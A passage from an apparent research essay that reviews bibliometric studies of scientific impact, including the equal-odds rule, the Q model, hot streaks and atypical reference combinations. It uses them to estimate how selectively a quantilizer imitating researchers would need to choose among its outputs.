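The conditions that most resemble feedback correlate most strongly with tail weight, while complexity, which might indicate a long chain of steps, has almost no correlation with it. This slightly favours cumulative advantage. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in tail weight, and the two conditions at the top of the table occur together so often that the data can hardly separate their effects. Many of the fitted exponents are also exactly 3.50, which looks like an upper limit in the software. Aguinis and colleagues also use "power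 law" loosely, for any distribution in which a small elite dominates.

Their clearest example involves 219 call-centre workers. The number of calls each worker made per hour followed a roughly normal curve, because time limits how many calls anyone can make. The revenue the same workers earned per hour had a much heavier tail, so the best workers looked more exceptional when measured by revenue than by calls.

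### What an imitator would have to copy

If the tail comes from multiplication, a system that imitates typical researchers has to become slightly better at every step. Suppose a typical researcher gets each of Shockley's eight steps right two-thirds of the time, and so finishes about 4 percent of the papers they start. A quantilizer that could rank attempts perfectly at every step would need a q of only 2/3 to get each step right. It would finish every paper, or 26 times as many as the typical researcher. Its hidden harm would be at most 26 times the ordinary level, even if the harm came from the whole sequence of steps. Selecting one finished paper in a million would raise that limit to a million times the ordinary level.

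Ranking is difficult because the system would have to predict whether a problem is worth working on before anyone has solved it, and whether a result is worth writing up before anyone has read it. If it is very bad at even one step, being good at the others won't help much. Some steps might be easy, since resubmitting a rejected paper takes mostly persistence, which software has unless it also imitates people's reluctance. But Shockley and Zener were explaining the number of papers, and a system that finishes 26 times as many ordinary papers may still be unable to write one that an ordinary researcher could not have written.

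If the heavy tail comes mostly from differences in recognition, typical researchers' work already contains more of the valuable ideas than citations suggest. A human-like prior trained on papers would contain those ideas too, because the training data can include obscure papers as well as famous ones. Imitating a great scientist would then matter less than finding good work that few people noticed. Citations would be a poor guide for that search, because a system that learned to rank ideas by citations would also learn to prefer ideas that were already famous.

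Cumulative advantage could also work through resources, if well-funded laboratories really do produce better science. The advantage would then come from equipment, staff and the time to use them, which a model can't acquire by imitating papers.

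## Volume and hit rate in the careers of top scientists

A scientist can produce ten times as many important papers as a colleague by writing ten times as many papers, or by writing the same number and succeeding ten times as often. A system that imitates researchers could match the first kind of scientist much more easily, because software can readily make more attempts. Drawing more samples from a human-like prior would reproduce top scientists' success if they mostly just try more often, but if their attempts are better, the system has to copy whatever makes them better.

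Studies of this question usually count hits, meaning papers above some citation threshold, such as the top 5 percent of their field and year. A scientist's hit rate is the share of their papers that are hits.

### The equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that hits rise in proportion to attempts, an idea known as the equal-odds rule. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as

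H = ρT + u,

where T is a scientist's total number of papers, H the number of hits, ρ the average hit rate and u the scientist's deviation from the average. If ρ is 0.05, a scientist with 20 papers should have about one hit and a scientist with 200 should have about ten.

Despite its name, the equal-odds rule allows people to differ in their chance of a hit with each paper, as long as hit rates are uncorrelated with volume. Forthmann and Dumas mention "mass producers", who publish a lot and attract few citations, and "perfectionists", who publish rarely but nearly always do well.

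Simonton found that within their careers, scientists and artists, on average, produce the most major works in the same years that they produce the most forgettable ones, and that the proportion of major works shows no trend with age. *And, not or* compares adjacent years in the careers of members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the more productive year, a member's most-cited paper usually had more citations and the least-cited one had fewer, while the average stayed about the same. This is the expected result of drawing more samples from the same distribution.

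The evidence across careers is similar. Among about 1.5 million inventors with US patents, the correlation between the number of patents and the average citations per patent was only 0.04. The corresponding correlation was 0.07 for about 20,000 scientists from many fields and practically zero for 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries. But a few very high averages can dominate correlations like these, which could hide a moderate link among everyone else.

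Hit rates can still differ. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed data on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons and found six whose citations were well above what their number of papers predicted. Elsberg was one of the most prolific, and an earlier ranking placed him among the ten most creative, but he fell close to the bottom of the 50 once they allowed for how much he had published.

Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014), in *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*, tested on a much larger scale whether volume could explain scientists' success. They created 1,000 "clones" of each of 996,288 authors. Each clone had as many papers as the real author, in the same years and fields, but each paper had the citation count of a randomly chosen paper from that year and field. Kaur and colleagues compared authors with their clones on the h-index, the largest number h for which someone has h papers with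 at least h citations each.

If only volume mattered, about 2 percent of authors would score more than two standard deviations above their clones, and about 2 percent would score more than two below. The actual figures were 23 and 11 percent. Many Nobel laureates scored far above their clones, including a few who had published so little that their h-index looked unremarkable. Winning the prize attracts citations, but the 2012 laureates also scored highly, and Kaur and colleagues collected the citation counts that spring, before the prizes were announced.

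### Where the best paper falls

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, built a model that separates volume, personal differences and luck. They began with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication. Only 5 percent of these physicists ever wrote a paper that reached 200 citations in that time.

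A physicist's most-cited paper turned out to be equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications, a pattern Sinatra and colleagues call the random-impact rule. For someone with 50 papers, the first, the 25th and the last each have a 2 percent chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

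To test the rule, Sinatra and colleagues kept each physicist's publication dates but shuffled the citation counts among the papers. The shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, but this happened in the shuffled careers too, so it reflects how many papers people write at each stage rather than a decline in ability with age. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found the same rule among film-makers, musicians, authors and scientists in other fields.

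If the best paper falls at random among a scientist's papers, scientists may differ only in how many papers they write. Sinatra and colleagues tested this with a null model that draws citations for every physicist's papers from the same distribution. The model reproduced the random position of the best paper but made two wrong predictions.

The null model predicts that physicists who publish more will tend to have a more highly cited best paper, because each paper is another random draw. In the real data, the best paper's citations also rose with the number of papers, but not at the predicted rate. The null model also failed to reproduce the relationship between a physicist's best paper and their other papers. Physicists with very highly cited papers tended to have well-cited papers throughout their careers. Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* summarizes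 the result as random draws from distributions that differ between scientists.

Simkin (2021) argues in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* that the second comparison contains an error. Sinatra and colleagues should have fixed the average of a physicist's other papers and calculated the expected best paper, but they did the reverse. The null model still fits worse after the correction, though by much less than their graph suggests.

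### The Q model

Sinatra and colleagues replaced the null model with one that has a single extra number for each scientist. If p is the potential of a project and Q is a fixed factor belonging to the scientist, then

impact = Q × p.

Everyone draws p from the same distribution. A scientist with a Q of 6 gets three times as many citations from any given project as a scientist with a Q of 2. Q and p are roughly lognormal, and so is N, the number of papers a scientist writes. The variances below are fitted, and the other two columns are calculated from the fit.

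| Quantity | Variance of its logarithm | Median | Range of the middle two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, potential of a project | 0.93 | 2.5 | 1.0 to 6.6 |
| Q, the scientist's factor | 0.21 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 4.0 |
| N, number of papers | 0.33 | 28 | 16 to 50 |

A physicist with a Q of 1.6, near the bottom of the middle range, gets about 10 citations from a project with a p of 6.6, near the top of the range for p. A physicist with a Q of 4.0, near the top of the range for Q, gets about the same number from a median project, which has a p of 2.5.

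Sinatra and colleagues estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting 0.92 (the mean of log p), and exponentiating the result. Because of the logarithms, one famous paper barely changes Q. If a scientist has 100 papers with 6 citations each and one of them rises to 6,000, total citations become 11 times as large, but Q rises by only 7 percent. Janosov and colleagues give an example from film, where Michael Curtiz, the director of *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8 and Christopher Nolan has a Q of 1,719.

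Q seems fairly stable. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q once from the first half of each career and once from the second. For 95 percent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. They also ranked physicists by Q, total citations, most-cited paper, h-index and number of papers. Nobel laureates were closest to the top in the ranking by Q and furthest from it in the ranking by number of papers. Q also ranked the laureates highest when only the early part of each career was used, which makes it less likely that fame from the prize explains the result.

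They also calculated how many citations a scientist's best paper should get. With 100 papers, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations for the best one, and a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. Recalculating from the fitted variances gives slightly higher numbers, about 34 and 280. Writing another 100 papers raises the expected count for the best paper by about 7 citations for the first physicist and more than 50 for the second, roughly 20 percent for both. The first physicist would have to write more than 400,000 papers, on average, to get one with 250 citations.

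The fitted covariance of 0.09 between the logarithms of Q and volume implies a correlation of 0.34, and physicists with twice as many papers have a Q about 20 percent higher. Sinatra and colleagues describe this link as slight, but it has a large effect on rare hits. Under the fitted model, physicists with twice as many papers have nearly four times as many papers above 200 citations, while the equal-odds rule would predict twice as many. The rule seems to be a good approximation for average citations in large mixed samples, but a poor one for these physicists' best papers.

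### What the fit implies about exceptional papers

The variances of log Q and log p add up to 1.14, of which log Q contributes 0.21, or 18 percent. The other 82 percent is variation between papers by the same physicist, so knowing who wrote a paper usually does little to help predict its citations.

Q is much more helpful for predicting extreme success. About one physicist in 730 reaches a Q of 10, which is three standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale. A physicist with a Q of 10 gets four times as many citations as the median physicist would from the same project, but is far more than four times as likely to pass a high citation threshold.

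| Citations after ten years | Chance per paper, median Q | Chance per paper, Q = 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 3 | 11 |
| More than 200 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 64 | 90 |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 15,000 | 850 |

The ratio grows because the curve for log p falls more steeply towards its end. To pass 200 citations, the median physicist needs a project 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the physicist with a Q of 10 needs one only 2.2 above it.

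A physicist one standard deviation above the mean in log N writes 1.8 times as many papers as the median physicist, and so has 1.8 times as many chances to pass any citation threshold, high or low. The advantage of a high Q grows with the threshold. A physicist one standard deviation above the mean in log Q is 2.7 times as likely as the median physicist to pass 40 citations with any given paper, 5.5 times as likely to pass 200, and 12 times as likely to pass 1,000. Top scientists write more papers and better ones, but the quality of the papers matters more for rarer achievements.

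Even so, most papers with more than 1,000 citations do not come from the highest-Q scientists, because those scientists are so rare. Assuming for simplicity that everyone writes the same number of papers, the most likely way for a paper to reach 1,000 citations is with a Q of 6.4 and a p of 155. About one physicist in 47 has a Q that high, but only about one project in 100,000 has that much potential, so the typical author of such a paper is a good scientist with an extraordinarily lucky project. Physicists with a Q of 10 or more write about 17 percent of the papers above 1,000 citations, and those in the top tenth for Q but below 10 write about 65 percent.

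An imitation of the best physicists would therefore still rarely write a great paper. If it wrote as well as a physicist with a Q of 10, about one in 15,000 of its papers would receive more than 1,000 citations. Working out how strongly a quantilizer would have to select among such papers requires a separate calculation.

These figures for extreme papers assume that the lognormal curve holds far beyond most of the data, and there are signs that it doesn't. The fitted model implies that the 2,887 physicists wrote roughly 80 to 100 papers with at least 200 citations, counting a joint paper once for each author. But 5 percent of the physicists, or about 144, had at least one such paper, so the real tail is already heavier than the fitted one at 200 citations. At 1,000 citations, the model implies only about 0.2 papers in the whole sample, so the data can hardly confirm the ratio of 850.

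If p followed a power law in the far tail, the ratio would stop growing. Suppose the number of projects with potential x falls as 1/x³, as in the earlier illustration with citation counts. The share above a high threshold then falls as the inverse square of the threshold, so a physicist with four times the Q is about 16 times as likely to pass it, however high it is. The best scientists seem to matter much less if the ratio is 16 than if it is 850.

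The 18 percent estimate is also uncertain. Janosov and colleagues applied the same model to about 1.2 million scientists and found that luck accounted for 52 to 56 percent of the variance in log impact, depending on the field, which leaves 44 to 48 percent for differences between people. Part of the gap between the two estimates may come from citation habits that vary within a broad field such as biology, because this variation would look like differences between people. Selection may also have made the 2,887 physicists unusually alike.

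With the larger share, the author of a typical 1,000-citation paper would be almost as exceptional as the project. If 46 percent of the variance lay between scientists and the total stayed at 1.14, the most likely author would be about one in 1,500 and the project about one in 4,000.

### What Q and p might really be

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge. They say they don't know how much it depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the field, and that the equations would be the same if it reflected those things instead. They found that leaving out any one collaborator changed Q very little, and that the model still worked when they divided credit among co-authors. This makes it unlikely that a single brilliant partner explains a high Q, but a physicist who spends a whole career at a famous laboratory could still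 have a high, stable Q because of the laboratory.

Their sample also excludes people who left physics after a few papers, and only about 1 percent of the original physicists met the conditions for inclusion. Sinatra and colleagues found the same patterns in six other disciplines and with looser conditions, so the random-impact rule seems reliable enough. But the spread of Q among everyone who starts a research career could be considerably wider than the fitted spread.

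Simkin argues that Q may not measure talent at all. Scientists often copy references from other papers, and studies of repeated misprints suggest that about 80 percent of citations arise this way. In his simulation, 1,000 equally able scientists each publish 25 papers, which first receive citations at random. In each later round, 90 percent of new citations are copied from earlier ones and 10 percent are self-citations. The chance that a citation is copied rises with the logarithm of the cited scientist's total citations.

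In more than half of Simkin's simulations, one scientist had written at least three of the 25 most-cited papers after 20 rounds, which represent ten years. The probability of this under the null model is 0.2 percent. The simulated data also looked much like the graphs that had led Sinatra and colleagues to introduce Q. The simulations model a form of cumulative advantage in which reputation carries over from one paper to another.

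Simkin adds that only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, isn't on it. But 27 percent of Abel laureates are on the list, compared with less than 1 percent of all mathematicians, so citations must have some relation to merit.

His simulation shows that a high Q is not proof of talent, but all its papers appear at the same moment, so it can't show whether a scientist's later papers would do better than the earlier ones. If reputation drives citations and grows with age, later papers should do better. According to the random-impact rule, they don't, which is fairly good evidence against reputation as the whole explanation. Reputation that scientists acquire very early and then keep, perhaps from a well-known supervisor or university, would still fit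 the data.

Calling p luck has a similar problem. The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), a blog about academic publishing, objects that randomness in such a model only means that the researchers haven't measured whatever determines the outcome. The cause matters for an AI system that ranks research proposals. A good ranking can pick a project out of the prior's many ordinary ones if an expert could have seen its great potential, but no ranking would have found it if the outcome depended on a surprise in the laboratory.

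The model also can't separate choosing a good project from doing it well, because only the product of Q and p is observable. If a scientist always chose projects with twice the usual potential, every paper would get twice the citations, and Sinatra and colleagues' method would assign that scientist twice the Q. The model therefore doesn't show that great scientists choose problems no better than anyone else, and choosing better problems may account for most of their advantage.

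### Hot streaks

Scientists seem to have better and worse periods, although the Q model treats Q as constant over a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied 20,040 scientists and confirmed that each of a scientist's top three papers falls at a random point in their career, but found that the three tend to fall close together. The top two were 1.57 times as likely to be back-to-back as in shuffled careers. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found the same clustering in a different database.

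Liu and colleagues explain this with a hot streak, a period during which a scientist's typical impact rises before falling back. About 90 percent of scientists had at least one, and most of those had exactly one. A streak typically lasted about 3.7 years and began at a random point in the scientist's sequence of papers. Since the best paper usually falls within the streak, its position is also random, which is consistent with the random-impact rule.

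The test of early and late Q could easily have missed such streaks. For example, a physicist might have 50 papers, ten of them in a streak that raises citations by 65 percent. If the whole streak falls in one half of the career, that half's average log impact rises by 0.2. But chance alone gives the difference between two halves of 25 papers a standard deviation of about 0.27, so a change of 0.2 would not stand out.

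Scientists did not publish more papers than usual during their streaks, so the gain was in impact per paper. The cause is unclear. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) tested several explanations, including a new topic, high-impact collaborators and a new grant, and none explained the start of streaks by itself. Moves to a new institution were less common at the start of a streak than expected by chance. An imitation of a scientist's average paper would miss whatever gave the papers from those few years their higher impact.

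Job conditions can change the hit rate too. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure, a permanent position, to five years after. Their hit rate was higher before tenure than after, where a hit is a paper in the top 5 percent of its subfield and year. Their most-cited paper also tended to come earlier than the random-impact rule predicts, while comparison groups outside the tenure system followed the rule. The academics turned to riskier topics after tenure, so the lower hit rate need not mean that they became less able.

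Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to measure how much of a person's success is permanent. They studied programmers who publish software packages, counting how many other packages came to depend on each one's work, and calculated how strongly the impacts of two works by the same person correlate. A permanent advantage should keep the correlation above zero however many works lie between the two, whereas momentum from a recent success should fade. If k is the number of steps between the works, the correlation is

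r(k) = A + Bρᵏ,

where A is the permanent part, B is the initial strength of the momentum, and ρ, which here has nothing to do with hit rates, is the fraction of it that survives each step. In their main analysis, which covered about 14,000 careers in each half of the data, the permanent part accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence. Even in the version of the analysis where momentum faded most slowly, about 85 percent of it was gone after five works.

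These results come from software packages, which may differ from scientific papers. More than half of the works in the main analysis also had no measured impact, which makes the permanent part look smaller than it is. But if science is at all similar, much of what the Q model treats as a fixed property of the scientist could be temporary. Ibrahim and Zaki also looked for a change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found none they could distinguish from the effect of programmers getting older.

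## Unusual combinations of prior knowledge in high-impact research

In the Q model, most of the variation in citations between papers comes from the potential of their projects, but the model doesn't explain why some projects have so much more potential than others. One theory is that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, and that the best combinations are unusual. Researchers have tested this on millions of papers, usually by treating each paper's reference list as a record of the ideas it combines.

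The best-known result is that highly cited papers tend to be very conventional apart from a few unusual combinations of prior knowledge. If this holds, a system that imitates scientists would have to depart from typical work in only a few places. But the measures behind this result are crude, and may partly track how many fields a paper draws on rather than how new its ideas are.

### Scoring a paper by its references

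In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. For every pair of references in each paper, they noted which two journals the references came from. A paper with 30 references has 435 such pairs. They then counted how often each pair of journals appeared together across a year's papers.

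Large journals appear together often simply because they are large, so the counts need a baseline. A computer program swapped references between papers at random, keeping the number of references in each paper, the number of citations each paper received and the spread of those citations over time. For each pair of journals, Uzzi and colleagues then calculated

z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

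A positive score means the two journals appear together more often than chance would predict. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one.

Uzzi and colleagues reduced each paper's list of z scores to two numbers. The median describes the core of the paper, and the 10th percentile describes its more unusual pairs. They counted a paper as conventional at the core if its median was in the upper half of all medians, and as novel at the edge if its 10th percentile was below zero.

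Very few references from a distant field are enough to make a paper's 10th percentile pair novel. In a paper with 30 references, one such reference appears in 29 of the 435 pairs, or 7 percent, which is too few to affect the 10th percentile. Two such references form 56 pairs with the other 28, or 13 percent, which is enough.

Most papers were extremely conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median above 99.5 and fewer than 3 percent had a median below zero. The next table shows how often each kind of paper was a hit, defined here as a paper in the top 5 percent for citations over eight years. The last column is calculated from the other two.

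| Kind of paper | Share of papers | Hit rate | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional core, novel edge | 6.7 percent | 9.11 percent | 12 percent |
| Conventional core only | 44 percent | 5.82 percent | 51 percent |
| Novel edge only | about a quarter | 5.33 percent | about a quarter |
| Neither | about a quarter | 2.05 percent | about a tenth |

Papers with both a conventional core and an unusual edge were nearly twice as likely as average to become hits, but they were so rare that they accounted for only one in eight hits. About half of all hits had a conventional core and no unusual edge.

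It isn't clear why a conventional core helps. It may improve the science or just make a new idea easier to accept. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in familiar geometry instead of the calculus he had developed, and that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds.

Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the analysis on about 38 million papers from another database. The same mix had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, but its advantage shrank. Its hit rate fell from 9.08 percent in the 1960s to 7.37 percent, about one and a half times the average, in the 2000s.

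### Surprise and outsiders

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) used a more demanding baseline than random shuffling. They trained a model on earlier research to predict which combinations would appear the following year, and called a paper surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. They scored a paper's contents (its subject keywords) separately from its contexts (the journals it cited). Their data covered about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

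An earlier version, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019), gives the formula. The model places every keyword in a set of hidden topics, where θ(i,d) is the probability that keyword i belongs to topic d. The surprise of a combination h is

−log Σ_d Π_i θ(i,d),

where the product runs over all the keywords in h and the sum over all topics. Suppose there are two topics, and a paper has three keywords that each belong to the first topic with probability 0.9. The sum is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73. If one of the three belongs to the second topic with probability 0.9 instead, the sum is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. One foreign keyword makes the combination eight times less probable, so a mostly conventional paper can still be very surprising by this measure.

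The model rated a real new combination of biomedical keywords as more probable than a random one 98 percent of the time. This is an easy test, since most random combinations are absurd, but it shows that researchers mostly stay close to what others have done.

Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10 percent by citations for its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Papers that were extreme in both were about five times as likely, and nearly half were hits. The 1985 paper that introduced Fura-2, a fluorescent dye that binds to calcium, was in the 99th percentile on both measures and has more than 16,000 citations.

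Nobel Prize-winning papers had surprising contents, but their contexts were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans suspect that disciplines give awards for advances within their own boundaries and undervalue work that crosses them.

They also examined who writes surprising papers. The chance of a hit rose gradually with the variety of an author's career or team. The distance between the journals where the authors had published before and the journal where the new paper appeared was a much stronger predictor. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. In the typical case, a scientist solves a problem that matters to people in a distant field.

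The figure of 3.5 applies only to outsiders whose papers got past the reviewers. If a biology journal rejects a physicist's paper, the attempt never enters the data, so the figure doesn't show that outsiders usually succeed. The 2019 version also found no significant advantage for outsiders among patents.

Recognition can also be slow. Evans and Wu report that atypical papers are nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to disrupt science, meaning that later work builds on them instead of their predecessors, but that the disruption takes ten years or more. A system that learned to rank ideas by early citations would undervalue such papers.

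### Do the scores measure novelty?

Random shuffling ignores the boundaries between fields, so it can replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology, as Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Co-citations in context*. When they shuffled the references of applied physics papers from 1985 this way, the number of references to genetics and heredity rose from one to 1,496. Against such a baseline, almost any pair of physics journals looks conventional, and a pair classed as novel may simply cross a field boundary.

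Bradley and colleagues then shuffled references only within the literature of a single field, and the general pattern disappeared. Among papers from 1995, with a hit defined as the top 1 percent, papers with a conventional core and no novel edge did best in immunology and metabolism, while those with a novel edge and no conventional core did best in applied physics. These are only three fields, and the best group also changed with the year and the definition of a hit. Bradley and colleagues also cite an earlier critique by Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans, which found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4 percent of all atypical pairs. Because such journals cover every science, citing one is weak evidence of a creative combination.

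Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) tested the score on 230,854 physics articles in *New and atypical combinations* and found that it overlaps with established measures of interdisciplinarity. A physics paper with a radical idea would therefore score low if it cited only physics.

Expert opinion gives the score some support. On the website F1000Prime, biologists and medical researchers recommend papers and tag them with their reasons. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references*, compared these tags with a revised version of the score for 23,206 papers. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher had 59 percent more "novel drug target" tags, 29 percent more "technical advance" tags and 18 percent more "hypothesis" tags, but only 7 percent more "new finding" tags. The score explained very little of the variation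 in any tag (the pseudo-R² was at most 3.3 percent). A rival score based on journal pairs that nobody had cited together before did worse, and papers that scored higher on it had fewer "new finding" tags.

Newer tests have not produced more favorable results for the original score. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, used tags from the same website for papers in the journal *PLoS ONE*. The original score agreed with the experts about hypotheses and drug targets, but it rated papers tagged as new findings as slightly more conventional than similar untagged ones. Their own score, based on the distance between a paper's subject terms, did better, but the differences were tiny. Papers tagged as new findings averaged 0.141 and the comparison papers 0.135, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.1. Their regressions also include each tagged paper five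 times, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

Experts may not be judging novelty alone, either. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) examines a machine learning conference that explicitly asked its reviewers to rate novelty. When reviewers strongly agreed about a paper's novelty, the conference accepted nearly all the papers they rated high and rejected nearly all the papers they rated low. An automated rater built on a language model had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, but the correlation vanished among accepted papers. The rater also failed a test in which the earlier literature contained an exact copy of the paper, so it had apparently been rating quality instead of novelty. None of the ten systems that Liu and Zhai tested did well on every test.

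Reference lists may not show where ideas come from. Bornmann and colleagues mention interviews in which scientists traced the ideas in their landmark papers to practical problems and conversations with colleagues. They used the references mostly to place the ideas in their field afterwards.

Research can be original without combining old topics, but citations may reward other kinds of originality less. In *Triadic Novelty*, Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) studied research on philanthropy and nonprofit organizations. Papers that linked distant topics received consistent recognition, while those that introduced a new topic often received little unless others took up the topic. In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the claims in 15,322 *Nature Communications* papers. Papers that claimed only new results had 43 percent higher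 odds of reaching the top 1 percent for citations than papers that claimed new theory, methods and results together.

### One unlikely step in a likely paper

Shi and Evans' surprise score measures how improbable a paper is under a learned prior, but their prior covers only keywords and journals. A language model's perplexity can provide a similar score for text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 is the same as if the model had given every token a probability of one in 20. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) calculates perplexity for papers published after each model's training data ended, and checks the score against 33 papers that scientists had named as surprising and 20 they had named as unsurprising. Replacing words with synonyms changed a paper's perplexity by less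 than half a standard deviation, so the score reflects more than the wording.

All of these studies looked at published papers. Before publication, researchers had dropped the unusual combinations that made no sense, and reviewers had rejected many of the rest. A model's unlikely outputs haven't been filtered this way, and most of them are probably bad, so the findings don't mean that a system should prefer whatever its prior rates as least likely.

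Raising the sampling temperature doesn't solve this, because it makes every step less conventional. Suppose a paper involves 20 choices, and for each one a model gives the conventional option a 95 percent probability and an unusual option 5 percent. At a temperature of 1, 38 percent of samples contain exactly one unusual choice. At a temperature of 2, the unusual option's probability rises to 19 percent, the average sample contains nearly four unusual choices, and only 7 percent of samples contain exactly one.

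With these invented numbers, the model quite often combines a conventional core with a single unusual choice at its ordinary temperature, provided the sampling rule doesn't remove unlikely options. The hard part is recognizing which unusual choices are good. If one in 50 is good, about one sample in 130 has a conventional core and a single good departure from it. A quantilizer that could recognize those samples would need a q of about 1/130, which is much less extreme than one in a million.

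But those samples would not match the work of a great scientist. Papers with the best mix of references are roughly twice as likely as the average paper to be in the top 5 percent. In the fitted Q model, a paper by a physicist with a Q of 10 is 11 times as likely to pass 40 citations as a paper by the median physicist. Only about 4 percent of papers reach that threshold, and the ratio is far larger at higher thresholds. The mix may not even cause the doubling, since better scientists may be more likely to write such papers. Adding two references from a distant field to an ordinary paper would presumably achieve nothing.

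### The alien space of science

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for sensible ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to have. They took 16,068 papers about language models and used a language model to break each one into short statements of method, such as a technique and the reason it works. They then grouped similar statements into 273 recurring "idea atoms", with an average of 3.4 in each paper.

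Two models then score any combination of atoms. The coherence model learned to predict the next atom in a paper from the others, and its score is the average log probability of the atoms in the combination. The availability model learned to match some of a researcher's atoms with the rest of the same person's work. It compares a new combination with 39,791 researchers and takes the median similarity among the closest matches, so one person who works on everything can't make an idea count as available. The system ranks combinations by

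(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

after putting both scores on the same scale. With β = 0 it picks the combinations most like existing papers, and with β = 1 it picks those that researchers are least likely to think of.

To test this, Artiles and colleagues trained both models only on papers from before 2025 and ranked all 1.14 million possible sets of three atoms. The top 10,000 by coherence alone included 762 of the 2,424 sets that appeared in papers from 2025, 36 times as many as expected by chance. Almost all of these 762 sets had already appeared in an earlier paper. The model found 72 percent of such repeated sets but only 2 percent of the 1,411 new ones, about twice the chance rate. Setting β to 0.4 raised the number of new sets found from 29 to 40 but lowered the total from 762 to 453. At β = 0.9 it found none at all. Some of the other top-ranked sets may still appear, since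 a year is a short time for an idea that nobody is well placed to have.

Artiles and colleagues also asked two commercial language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose novel but feasible sets from the same list of atoms. After 300 separate requests, Claude produced the equivalent of 57 distinct ideas and Gemini 97, compared with 225 for the new system and 250 for random choice. Both models' ideas clustered around interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. When an automated research program developed ten of Claude's ideas into reports, the number about interpretability rose from two to eight.

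Much of this narrowness came from making the requests separately, since neither model had access to its earlier suggestions. When Claude produced all 300 ideas in a single request, the number of distinct ideas rose to 198. But a quantilizer that draws its candidates independently would also draw many near-copies of the same idea.

The evidence that the new system's ideas are better is weak. Ten experts each rated one idea per method. The new system and Claude tied with an average of 4.03, while random sets averaged 3.75 and Gemini 3.68. Claude wrote up the ideas for every method, and could apparently turn almost any three atoms into a decent proposal. The system did somewhat better than the others when a language model judged larger samples. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that develops commercial tools for finding research ideas.

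The system can only recombine atoms already in the literature, so it can't supply a new basic concept. It also loses some of the protection that a human-like prior is meant to provide. Artiles and colleagues warn that the availability score can't distinguish combinations nobody has thought of from those that researchers avoid for ethical or safety reasons. They therefore advise against using the method in fields with dangerous applications without a dedicated safety analysis.

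## How rare the most transformative scientists are

Papers with a good unusual combination are fairly common, but scientists whose work changes a whole field are much rarer. If a system can reach their kind of work only by selecting among imitations of researchers in general, the fraction of scientists who do such work gives a rough idea of how small q has to be. There is no agreed definition of who counts as a field-changing scientist, or as a scientist at all, and reasonable choices put the fraction anywhere from one in a few thousand to one in more than ten million.

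### Who counts as transformative

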